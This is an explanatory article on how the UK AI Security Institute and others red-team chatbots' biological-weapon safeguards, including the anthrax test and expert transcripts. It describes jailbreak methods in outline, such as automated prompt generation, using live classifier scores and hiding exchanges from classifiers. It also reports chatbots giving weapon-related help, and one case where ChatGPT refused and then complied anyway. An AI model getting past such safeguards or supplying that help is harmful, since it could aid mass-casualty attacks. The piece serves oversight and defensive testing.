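# Bioweapon safeguards in ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots after the UK AI Security Institute's anthrax test

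## The AI Security Institute and the safeguards it tests

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced AI models, including those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its staff test what dangerous help a model can give and how well the developer's safeguards prevent it. These safeguards include both how the company trains the model and the filters, monitoring and account bans it adds. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that the institute's testers had got an unnamed chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, and that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

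The anthrax test result may be as damning as it sounds, but that depends partly on what the testers can demand from the companies and which safeguards they were attacking.

### A tester without powers

The institute has its origins in a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Sunak told The New York Times that the pace of progress had surprised even them. That November he announced the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better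 reflected the focus on risks with security implications, and he listed chemical and biological weapons first among his examples.

The New York Times put the AI Security Institute's staff at roughly 100. The institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, so the total is presumably somewhat higher. The newspaper also reported £360 million in government money, but didn't say over what period. The institute lists £66 million a year, so £360 million would be about five and a half years' funding. HM Treasury announced another £120 million in October 2026 in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

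The institute's funding gives it no authority over the companies. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), its founding policy paper, states that the institute is not a regulator, is not responsible for decisions to release a model, and does not aim to designate any system as "safe". In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would add binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* page. When the testers break a safeguard, they tell the company, which decides how to respond.

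The institute also needs the companies' consent to access unreleased models. In September 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had kept its newest model from the institute, the first time the company had left British testers out of its pre-release evaluations. About a week earlier, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, according to a government spokesperson quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

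That same month, the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from the British until American officials had checked them, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). Washington had reversed course by 12 October, when the Cabinet Office confirmed in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was confident about access to those models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed," Narayan told Bloomberg.

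It is less clear how much the testers learn about the models they do get. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create the top models, while the institute advertises "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the training details, but the two accounts are not enough to establish this.

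Outsiders learn even less, especially about biology. In *Our Research Agenda*, the AI Security Institute describes its work on hacking at some length but declines to give details of its work on "dual-use science", meaning scientific abilities that can be used for good or harm. The obvious reason is that a full account of a successful biological test would help readers who want to cause harm. The secrecy means the public mostly gets the headline result without the method.

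### Why biology, and why anthrax

Every safety framework that the leading AI developers had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The reason for this attention to biology is not obvious, since people can also try to misuse chatbots for fraud, hacking or propaganda.

Anthropic gives two main reasons. The first is the scale of the worst case, since a virus, unlike a bomb, could spread far beyond its first victims. The second is that the material obstacles have shrunk. Synthetic DNA has become cheaper and basic laboratory equipment is easy to buy, so protection now depends more on would-be attackers lacking knowledge, which a chatbot can supply. The internet already holds a great deal of information on dangerous biology, but much of it is contradictory or wrong. Unlike a web page, a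 sufficiently good model might answer a follow-up question when an experiment fails.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other sources, such as web search. A chatbot that repeats an encyclopedia entry provides almost no uplift, even if a screenshot of its answer looks alarming.

Anthropic considers AI-assisted biological attack a low-probability, high-impact scenario and acknowledges that its staff disagree about the size of the risk. The company is not a neutral judge, because it has a commercial reason to play down its product's dangers and some reason to talk up the product's capabilities.

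Anthrax is a disease caused by the bacterium *Bacillus anthracis*, which mostly infects grazing animals. The bacterium forms dormant spores that can survive for decades, and a person who inhales enough of them can die without prompt treatment. Several states turned the spores into weapons during the twentieth century because they are so hardy. In 2001 someone posted letters containing spores to American news organisations and two US senators; five people died and 17 others fell ill.

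But inhaled anthrax does not normally pass from one person to the next, so an attack harms only the people whom the spores reach. It could still kill many people, but it differs from the self-spreading epidemic behind Anthropic's first reason. The 2001 case also fits poorly with the fear that AI could help people who lack scientific training. The FBI concluded that the sender, who died before any trial, was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, and such a person would hardly have needed a chatbot.

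### What happens to a prohibited question

When a user asks a well-defended chatbot for instructions for making a biological weapon, the request has to get past several safeguards that work in different ways.

The most basic of them is refusal, the model's trained behaviour of declining a request. During training, the developer shows the model many examples of requests it should turn down, until it tends to answer similar ones with some version of "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". Refusal is a habit learned by the same network that answers ordinary requests, not a rule written into it, so changes in wording or context can weaken the habit. A model can also over-refuse, which means declining a harmless request, such as a microbiology student's homework question, because it resembles a dangerous one.

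Some developers therefore add a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels the user's prompt as allowed or prohibited. The system can then block the request regardless of how the main model would have responded. The classifier only labels text and doesn't reply to the user, so flattery or a cover story that works on the chatbot may not work on it.

A question can look innocent or hide its purpose and still lead the model to produce dangerous text, so a classifier also checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Anthropic's classifiers scan both what the user types and what Claude writes in real time, and they are built to stop only a small range of dangerous material.

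The slowest safeguard is account review. Automated systems and staff look for signs of misuse in a user's activity, and the company can then warn or ban the user. This may come too late to stop any single answer, but it can reveal a purpose that only becomes clear over several questions.

The failure rates of these protections can be multiplied together only if the failures are independent. In that case, if refusal failed on one prohibited request in ten and the classifiers missed one in ten, only one in a hundred would get through. But an attacker looks for a single phrasing that defeats every protection at once, so the failures are not independent. Testers therefore learn little about the whole system from testing a single safeguard. For this reason, the institute planned in its founding paper both to attack complete systems and to study individual components more closely.

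Developers could make every check stricter, but this would block more harmless questions from ordinary users. A classifier that wrongly blocks one harmless question in a thousand would block 10,000 out of ten million harmless biology questions, many of them from students, doctors and vaccine researchers. One partial remedy is trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users help that the company blocks for everyone else.

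These safeguards also depend on the company running the model on its own computers. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, the people who run it can leave out the prompt check, the answer check and the account review. Only the safeguards built into the model remain, and users can remove those by retraining it.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. The institute looks for jailbreaks with a red team, a group of testers who attack a system, with permission from its owner or a government, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does.

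The institute's founding paper stated in 2023 that existing safeguards could not prevent determined people from misusing AI systems, so it is not very surprising that skilled testers got past a chatbot's safeguards in 2026. It is more useful to know how long they took, how much skill and computing they needed, and how much they got from the chatbot.

How much a jailbreak matters depends largely on whether it is universal, meaning that it works across many different prohibited requests without a redesign. An ordinary jailbreak might extract one answer and then fail on the next question. That can be enough for an embarrassing news story, but it is much less useful to someone trying to make a weapon, who would need help with planning, materials and technique, and again each time something went wrong.

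As a hypothetical example, suppose a project requires 40 prohibited answers and each takes five hours of fresh work to extract. The attacker would need 200 hours, and every failed attempt would give the company another chance to notice the account. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker might spend 50 hours finding it and then ask all 40 questions in an afternoon. The attacker would in effect again have the patient assistant that Anthropic worries about. Account review could still catch the user, but it would have far fewer failed attempts as evidence.

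Finding universal jailbreaks used to require skilled manual work. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a technique that generates them automatically, even against the best-defended systems.

### Capability thresholds

Strong safeguards are expensive and annoy legitimate users, so companies do not put them on every model. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger protection. The reasoning is that a model too weak to help anyone make a weapon needs little protection, but that stronger safeguards should be in place before a model becomes capable of helping.

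In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. Within a year, Claude had gone from trailing world-class experts to comfortably beating them on a test of troubleshooting in virology labs. Because of results like this, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with only a basic scientific education make biological weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on the web.

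Both companies called this a precaution. They said only that they could not rule out their models enabling a novice to make a weapon, and neither had shown that a model could do so. They had also written the thresholds themselves, and no regulator decided when a model had crossed one.

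## What the April and May 2026 reports showed, chatbot by chatbot

The anthrax test took place at the institute's London offices on a Tuesday shortly before 24 May 2026, when The New York Times published its account. It may have been 12 May, when the newspaper photographed the institute's chief technology officer there. Four AI experts asked a chatbot in various ways for a list of the ingredients for making anthrax, and the chatbot declined. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts. Eventually the chatbot produced a list of materials and equipment, with step-by-step instructions for making anthrax at home. The newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons.

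About a month earlier, on 29 April, The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) had described a separate set of conversations, which biosecurity experts had shared with the newspaper. This article did name ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Neither article reported that British government testers got anthrax recipes out of every famous chatbot, although merging the two stories can easily give that impression.

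### The unnamed chatbot

The trained refusal worked at first. Four specialists reworded the request by hand and failed to get the instructions, so a casual user who typed something similar would probably have failed too. The chatbot gave the instructions only after the testers automated the attack. The need for automation is a limited barrier, because one skilled person could easily share the software with any number of people who could never have written it.

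The New York Times didn't report how long the attack took or how much computing power it used. It also didn't report whether the successful prompts worked on other prohibited requests, so readers can't tell whether the testers had found a universal jailbreak or a way to extract one answer.

The newspaper also didn't mention any check of the recipe by a microbiologist. It described the people in the room as experts in artificial intelligence and called the product a "lethal mixture", an odd term for a bacterium. The institute may well have checked the instructions privately, but the public evidence shows only that the chatbot produced something that looked like a recipe.

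### ChatGPT and Claude in the May article

The only result in the May article that names ChatGPT is about hacking. The red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version in about six hours. Claude and Gemini appear only as examples in the sentence about safety gaps in every leading model. The article therefore doesn't support the common reading that the institute found the same anthrax weakness in ChatGPT and Claude.

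The institute also told The New York Times that it had got AI systems to give instructions for chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. The newspaper did not report which systems did which. The gap in Claude could therefore concern biology, chemistry, hacking or something else. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes the general claim more mildly. It says that safeguards are improving but vulnerabilities remain, and that the best-protected models take longer to break.

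The common reading is true only if the unnamed chatbot was ChatGPT or Claude and the other of those two failed a similar test that the newspaper did not describe. That is possible, but the unnamed chatbot could also be Gemini, Grok (from Elon Musk's company xAI) or something less well known. The newspaper called it only an AI chatbot and did not say it was a leading model.

The May article doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude is safe either. The institute referred to more than one system when describing its chemical and biological results. The Next Web reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco later got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The three chatbots may well share some weakness in biology, but the May article isn't good evidence for it.

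In a separate exercise in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave details of how to weaponise anthrax, according to The Guardian's *ChatGPT offered bomb recipes and hacking tips during safety tests* (2025). VentureBeat reported that two more OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, also gave detailed help with biological weapons. Overall, Anthropic judged that these three models "often looked somewhat more concerning than either Claude model".

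Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its rival, although in the same exercise it rated another OpenAI model, o3, as better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. The ratings covered general behaviour, so they don't rank the models on biology. But they suggest that "ChatGPT" is too broad a label for this kind of claim, because OpenAI's models differed so much from one another.

In January 2026 the British radio station LBC got Grok to offer information on weaponising anthrax, according to *‘Deviousness and cunning’*, an article from the business magazine Inc. that SarkariForms republished. Neither this result nor the GPT-4.1 result has any known connection to the institute's test.

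The May article includes no reply from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and none of them appears to have commented on it publicly since. The maker of the unnamed chatbot could hardly have replied without identifying itself. In June, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft wrote to Congress about bioweapon safeguards (Fortune, 2026), but not in response to the institute's findings.

The closest thing to a company response is a comment from Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team. He told The New York Times that when companies get the institute's results, they generally "try to fix it, report something back to us." The newspaper did not report whether anyone had fixed the anthrax problem.

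### The April transcripts

The New York Times's April article draws on more than a dozen conversations. Most of the examples it describes came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has warned about synthetic biology for years and has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. Esvelt often questions chatbots as a version of himself, a scientist exploring virology. That makes some of the results harder to judge, because developers usually intend their chatbots to help scientists with virology.

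Esvelt's ChatGPT example concerned the spread of material through the air. ChatGPT repeatedly warned about the dangers and declined to model the dispersal of biological material, explicitly including pollen, saying the answer would be "too easy to repurpose for harm". It then modelled how pollen would spread over a large city. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Even if OpenAI is right about the harm, the safeguard failed, because ChatGPT provided a model it had said it would not provide.

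The newspaper's reporters also tried a standard jailbreak on ChatGPT, which then discussed details of a lethal virus. Esvelt had helped prepare a demonstration featuring the same virus in 2023. ChatGPT had given him accurate instructions for assembling a pathogen, and a colleague then carried the unassembled components into a White House meeting in a box. The new result is hard to compare with the older one because "discussed details" could mean anything from the virus's history to laboratory methods. The OpenAI spokesperson said the company regularly monitored for jailbreaks.

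Claude gave Esvelt a recipe for a new toxin that would act on rodents. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed, distinguishing between "producing plausible-sounding text and giving someone what they'd need to act". Their dispute is mostly about the adaptation to people, which Claude did not supply. Both could be right, since the answer may not have been a usable weapon recipe even if a trained person could turn it into one. The newspaper reported no test of how difficult that would be.

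Sanderford also said Anthropic had set its refusal thresholds aggressively and accepted that Claude would refuse some harmless questions. In another conversation, though, Claude refused questions about a crop disease and offered to switch the reporters to an older model, which answered. Anthropic said it had designed the switch deliberately.

Google's products produced the widest range of content. Gemini listed five pathogens that could harm the cattle industry and estimated the economic damage from each. In a different chat, it gave advice on evading airport security. An anonymous scientist in the American Midwest asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The scientist found mistakes in the 8,000-word response but thought it could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

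A Google spokesperson said the company's own biology experts had examined Esvelt's chats and found the information publicly available and not harmful. Those chats came from an earlier version of Gemini. The spokesperson added that Google's newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" inquiries, including the request for the virus protocol.

If none of the answers could help anyone cause harm, as Google said, it is not obvious why the company needed to block some of them. Google could reasonably say that it was being cautious, but it would then be conceding that its earlier safeguards had been too loose. The newspaper also cited a new report in which Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological prompts.

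In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. The chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist known treatments and then outlined an attack, including how to maximise casualties and avoid getting caught. This was the most disturbing conversation, but it can't be attributed to any of the three companies because Relman, citing a confidentiality agreement, did not name the one that hired him. The company added some safeguards after the test, but Relman thought them insufficient. The released chatbot may have had stronger safeguards than the version he tested.

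### Who judged the transcripts

The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity but did not publish a tally of their verdicts, so readers can't tell whether all seven found the chats dangerous.

Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought chats with logistical details could help skilled biologists brainstorm and refine an attack. He said experienced attackers have major trouble turning a virus into a weapon, but not necessarily making one. Others cited recent research on how people could misuse AI models for biological warfare.

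The newspaper also quoted Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, without specifying whether he was one of the seven. Palacios doubted that an amateur could build a virus from a chatbot's instructions, and compared the task to taking apart and reassembling a Swiss watch. But he too worried about experienced people using AI.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all told the newspaper that the chats did not contain enough detail to allow someone to cause harm. Whether that is true depends largely on the person's training. Kuhn and Palacios were worried about trained people, while Anthropic had added its stricter protections with beginners in mind. A conversation can be useless to a beginner and still save a biologist time, so the companies and the experts may both be right, and may disagree less than the article makes it seem.

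The companies' other defence, that the information was already public, is weaker. It works for a single fact that anyone could look up, but less well for a ranking or a plan that combines many facts, since the user would otherwise have to do that work. It works worst for what alarmed Relman, who said that the chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", because people can't search for something that hasn't occurred to them.

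Readers can't settle the argument because the newspaper, for safety reasons, did not publish the full transcripts. They have to judge claims made by people with interests of their own. The companies sell the chatbots. Esvelt wants the companies to withhold much more biological information from everyone except approved users, and hopes public scrutiny will push them to improve. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the article. These interests don't make anyone wrong, but an independent panel with a published scoring method would have been more persuasive.

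SarkariForms reproduces longer statements that Inc. magazine obtained from Google and Anthropic. Google argued that the answers lacked "actionable specificity" and said that the model behind them was no longer available in the Gemini app. Anthropic said that the transcripts gave no "actionable assistance". OpenAI and xAI did not respond to the magazine.

Both companies relied on the word "actionable" without explaining how they had tested for it. An answer might count as actionable if a beginner could follow it unaided, or if it removed one obstacle for an expert, and the transcripts could meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

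The only step-by-step virus protocol that the newspaper described from the recent chats came from Google's tool. Claude's main example was a toxin recipe, and ChatGPT's was about dispersal. Later accounts blurred these differences. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, claims that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all gave scientists detailed, step-by-step instructions for creating and deploying biological weapons.

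The OECD entry also classes the whole story as an incident, meaning that harm has occurred. One reason is that the newspaper mentioned the arrest in India of a doctor accused of planning a ricin attack after consulting ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. That arrest is separate from the transcripts and isn't evidence that any of them helped anyone.

The companies' replies also changed in the retelling. OpenAI's spokesperson had said that one example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. Wilkins, in *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, reported this as a comment on expert stress testing in general. That made OpenAI appear to dismiss the whole exercise, a much less defensible position than the one it took.

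### What a demonstration leaves out

A single successful attack proves that the attack is possible but doesn't show how often it works, which matters a great deal when the attacker can make thousands of attempts. If a chatbot gives a prohibited answer once in every 2,000 attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 0.5% chance of getting the answer. An algorithm that makes 5,000 attempts has about a 92% chance. A well-designed algorithm would do better, because it can adjust its prompts after each failure.

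So the May result could have come from a chatbot that almost never fails for ordinary users, or from one that fails often once someone finds the right approach. The New York Times didn't report whether account review was active during the test, or whether the testers had public or special access to the chatbot.

The April article has a different problem, selection bias. Esvelt and the other experts shared the conversations that worried them, and nobody reported how many attempts ended in refusal. More than a dozen alarming chats out of 20 would suggest much weaker safeguards than the same number out of 2,000.

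Journalists can do better than this without publishing anything dangerous. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes tests of four of OpenAI's most advanced models, two of them available in ChatGPT, that produced hundreds of responses with instructions for weapons or other serious harm. One topic was how to disguise a biological weapon. An expert would still have to judge whether the answers were correct, but hundreds of failures are harder to dismiss as a fluke, and readers know which company's models produced them.

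Specialist testers usually identify the version as well. In April 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reported on two pre-release checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both were fairly reliable at refusing or redirecting questions about dual-use biology.

Versions matter because companies keep changing their safeguards, sometimes without releasing a new model. For *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio ran the same set of biology prompts over three months. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% because Google had added a block outside the model. Meanwhile, refusals by GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell, and those by Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A chat from the previous summer, like Relman's, is therefore poor evidence of how the same company's chatbot would respond today.

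## How the institute tests with AI companies and reports what it finds

The May article had little on what happens after a successful attack, apart from Xander Davies's remark that companies generally try to fix what the institute reports. OpenAI and Anthropic gave more detail on 12 September 2025, when each published an account of its work with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) deals directly with biological safeguards, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) with the classifiers that guard Claude. Anthropic mostly credits the findings to "government red-teamers", so readers can't tell which ones came from the UK institute.

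Each company chose which findings to publish and had an obvious interest in making the work sound productive. But the institute welcomed both accounts in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and directed readers to them, so it presumably didn't find them misleading. It also said the work was meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help developers secure their systems. Its findings therefore go to officials as well as companies. The institute uses them in its dealings with national security partners and other countries, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

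### What the testers can see

The institute began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and three months before it released GPT-5. A team of biosecurity experts and specialists in attacking AI systems looked for universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI gave the testers its internal policy on biological misuse and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. It also supplied versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and it switched off individual protections so that the testers could attack the others separately. The testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, the AI models that check conversations for prohibited content. That reasoning may show them why a request was blocked, which ordinary users aren't told.

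Anthropic let the government testers try several early versions of its classifiers before release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 50 out of 100, and a tester rewords a request so that its score drops from 95 to 60. The classifier still blocks the request, but the tester can see that the rewording helped, which an outsider without the scores could not.

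Anthropic also provided models with different levels of protection, from none to the full set, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. The unprotected models also helped testers judge whether a jailbreak had really worked. A jailbroken model sometimes gives a vague or mistaken answer, which testers could compare with the same model's unprotected answer.

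The testers also received documents, including descriptions of how Anthropic's defences fitted together, the weaknesses it already knew about and the specific requests it prohibited. Neither company mentions sharing how it trains its main models, so the "privileged access" the institute advertises seems to cover mostly safeguards.

### From a report to a repair

In each round of testing, the institute's testers attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The two teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration so the testers could follow up on a finding. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the government testers during critical phases.

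The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. A company that receives one has to reproduce the attack before its engineers can work out which part of the system failed. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single success may have been luck.

Depending on which part had failed, OpenAI responded to the institute's reports by changing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, or retraining its classifiers on particular weaknesses. The institute also found faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Tests of the classifier alone would have missed these faults, because the content never reached it. OpenAI said that testing the complete product was especially useful.

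The institute also found a set of universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring, some by hand and some with automated attacks. OpenAI used them both to improve the monitoring and to measure the improvement. This is a sensible way to repair known weaknesses, but a score measured on the same jailbreaks could overstate how well the monitoring handles new ones. OpenAI published no score from these tests.

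Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses that the government testers reported, but restructured its whole defence in response to one universal jailbreak. The jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers, and Anthropic concluded that the same underlying weakness would allow other attacks. Of the findings Anthropic describes, this was probably the most valuable to the company, because patching each example separately may leave a company open to slightly different attacks.

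The work was unfinished when Anthropic published. The testers had recently built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic wrote only that it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

Conventional software flaws can be much quicker to fix than jailbreaks. In July 2025, CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT agent and combined them with an attack on the AI model. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker impersonate a user on websites where that user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Programmers can often close such holes by correcting a few lines of code, but a jailbreak exploits what a model has learned from an enormous amount of text, which can't be corrected that way.

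### What a real attacker lacks

This access makes the institute's successes harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that real attackers can't read its monitors' reasoning or see the details of its safeguard design. During the tests, OpenAI had also disabled its system for banning accounts. A member of the public who sent the same prompts might have been banned long before finding anything.

OpenAI said that by the end of the 2025 work, finding a universal attack that evaded the full moderation system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. The company concluded that its monitoring would probably detect anyone trying to develop such an attack and that the person would eventually be banned. It also reported that the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

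Suppose developing a jailbreak sets off 600 warnings and the company bans an account after 30. The attacker would need 20 accounts, and the company might notice that they were linked. This would deter most people, though perhaps not a well-funded group.

But bans mainly protect against the development of a jailbreak. Anyone who receives a finished one can avoid the 600 warnings. They may not need the special access either, because a jailbreak found with the help of live scores may still work without them.

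Real attackers also have advantages that the institute lacks. There can be thousands of them, they can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale, and only one has to succeed. A time such as "six hours" is how long one expert team needed under particular conditions. It isn't a good estimate of how long a stranger would need, which could be shorter or longer. It would be more informative if testers with this much help failed, since outsiders would probably struggle too.

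The same problem affects the anthrax test. The test showed that the chatbot's refusals and any active filters could fail. But if the institute was exempt from bans, as it was at OpenAI in 2025, the test did not show that an ordinary customer could have sent thousands of automated prompts without losing the account.

### The unverified fix to GPT-5.5

In April 2026 the institute published its tests of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. The tests dealt mainly with hacking. The red team found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks that took the model many steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This is probably the same six-hour attack that The New York Times mentioned in May.

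OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute tried to check the final version but couldn't because of a configuration problem. GPT-5.5 went on sale without the institute's confirmation that the updates worked.

Shakeel Hashim criticised this in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), arguing that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word, and that government testing is of limited use if the testers can't verify a repair and the company doesn't have to listen to them. Hashim called this a private company "grading its own homework" and thought the same could happen at Anthropic. Hashim believed neither company should decide alone whether a model is safe enough to release.

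OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks. Hashim acknowledged this, and accepted that the new safeguards might be robust and that monitoring and bans gave further protection. The criticism was that nobody independent of OpenAI had established that the safeguards were robust.

How serious the gap was depends on what one wanted the institute to verify. A company can check whether a repair stops a known attack by running the attack again, and there is no particular reason to think OpenAI would get this wrong. Finding out whether a small variation would get through is much harder. It takes skilled people who are trying to defeat the safeguards, and the institute had just shown that it had them. OpenAI's own assurance was therefore a weaker substitute for the missing test of variations than for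 a rerun of the known attack.

### GPT-5.6 and later models

Tests of the next model give some idea of what a further test might have found. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports several rounds of testing with the institute. The testers again had the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies and live feedback from the classifiers. They found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its full abilities on public hacking tests.

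OpenAI wrote that it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute reported. The institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. These findings seem to strengthen Hashim's complaint, because the repairs to GPT-5.5 had evidently not given OpenAI a general solution. They don't prove that the final GPT-5.5 fix had failed, since GPT-5.6 was a different model with additional safeguards.

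The card's wording is also more cautious about the institute's findings than about those of four private testing organisations. OpenAI stated that it had mitigated all of the private testers' findings before launch, but said only that it had "worked to" mitigate the institute's. It reported no final round in which the institute tried and failed. This may just be loose drafting, but a company would normally mention such a result if it had one.

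OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of AI-chip time, and it published how the best one performed before and after repairs. With the safeguards running, that jailbreak let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After the repairs, the model completed none. This is useful evidence about that attack, but the institute's testers were finding others in hours.

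This part of the card gives no biological result. OpenAI uses the same basic monitor design for biology and hacking, but it trains the models separately on each subject and applies different policies, so a universal jailbreak for hacking requests might not work on even one question about a virus. The institute may have tested biology and found nothing, found something that OpenAI kept out of the card, or not tested biology in those rounds. The published result doesn't favour any of these explanations.

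A dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a government body can check a repair when it has a working version and enough reason to do so. Anthropic sells Fable 5, a general-purpose model, with extra safeguards, and offers the same underlying model with fewer safeguards to selected partners as Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that it should have declined to look for. Their report reached the US government, which imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after release. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

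According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The US government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often, which Anthropic said it would try to reduce.

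Anthropic described the Amazon finding as minor and said several weaker models could identify the same flaws, though it had good reason to play the finding down. If that description is even roughly right, a narrow jailbreak took Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks, while OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though the institute publicly expected more universal jailbreaks. The outcomes depended less on how severe the findings were than on who received them, because the US government could restrict a product while the British institute could only send a report.

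The institute had also tested Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models covers this work in its chapter on hacking. Anthropic concluded overall from internal and external tests that breaking those safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. On 30 June the company added that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which, if accurate, means the institute hadn't either. But ranking Fable 5 above GPT-5.6 on this basis would be rash without knowing how long the institute spent on each and what access it had.

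Fewer results are public after that. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its September release, but the safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains no jailbreak result from the institute. It reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak meeting OpenAI's criteria, which include how much prohibited help an attack unlocks and how much it damages the model's abilities. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop hacking tools, and it added protections against them.

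OpenAI had also started to use old jailbreaks as a permanent set of tests. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes rerunning attacks from earlier testing periods to check that they still fail, and a team that responds to new attacks around the clock. The reruns should prevent fixes from being lost unnoticed when OpenAI releases its next model, but the company still depends on someone finding new attacks before it can respond to them.

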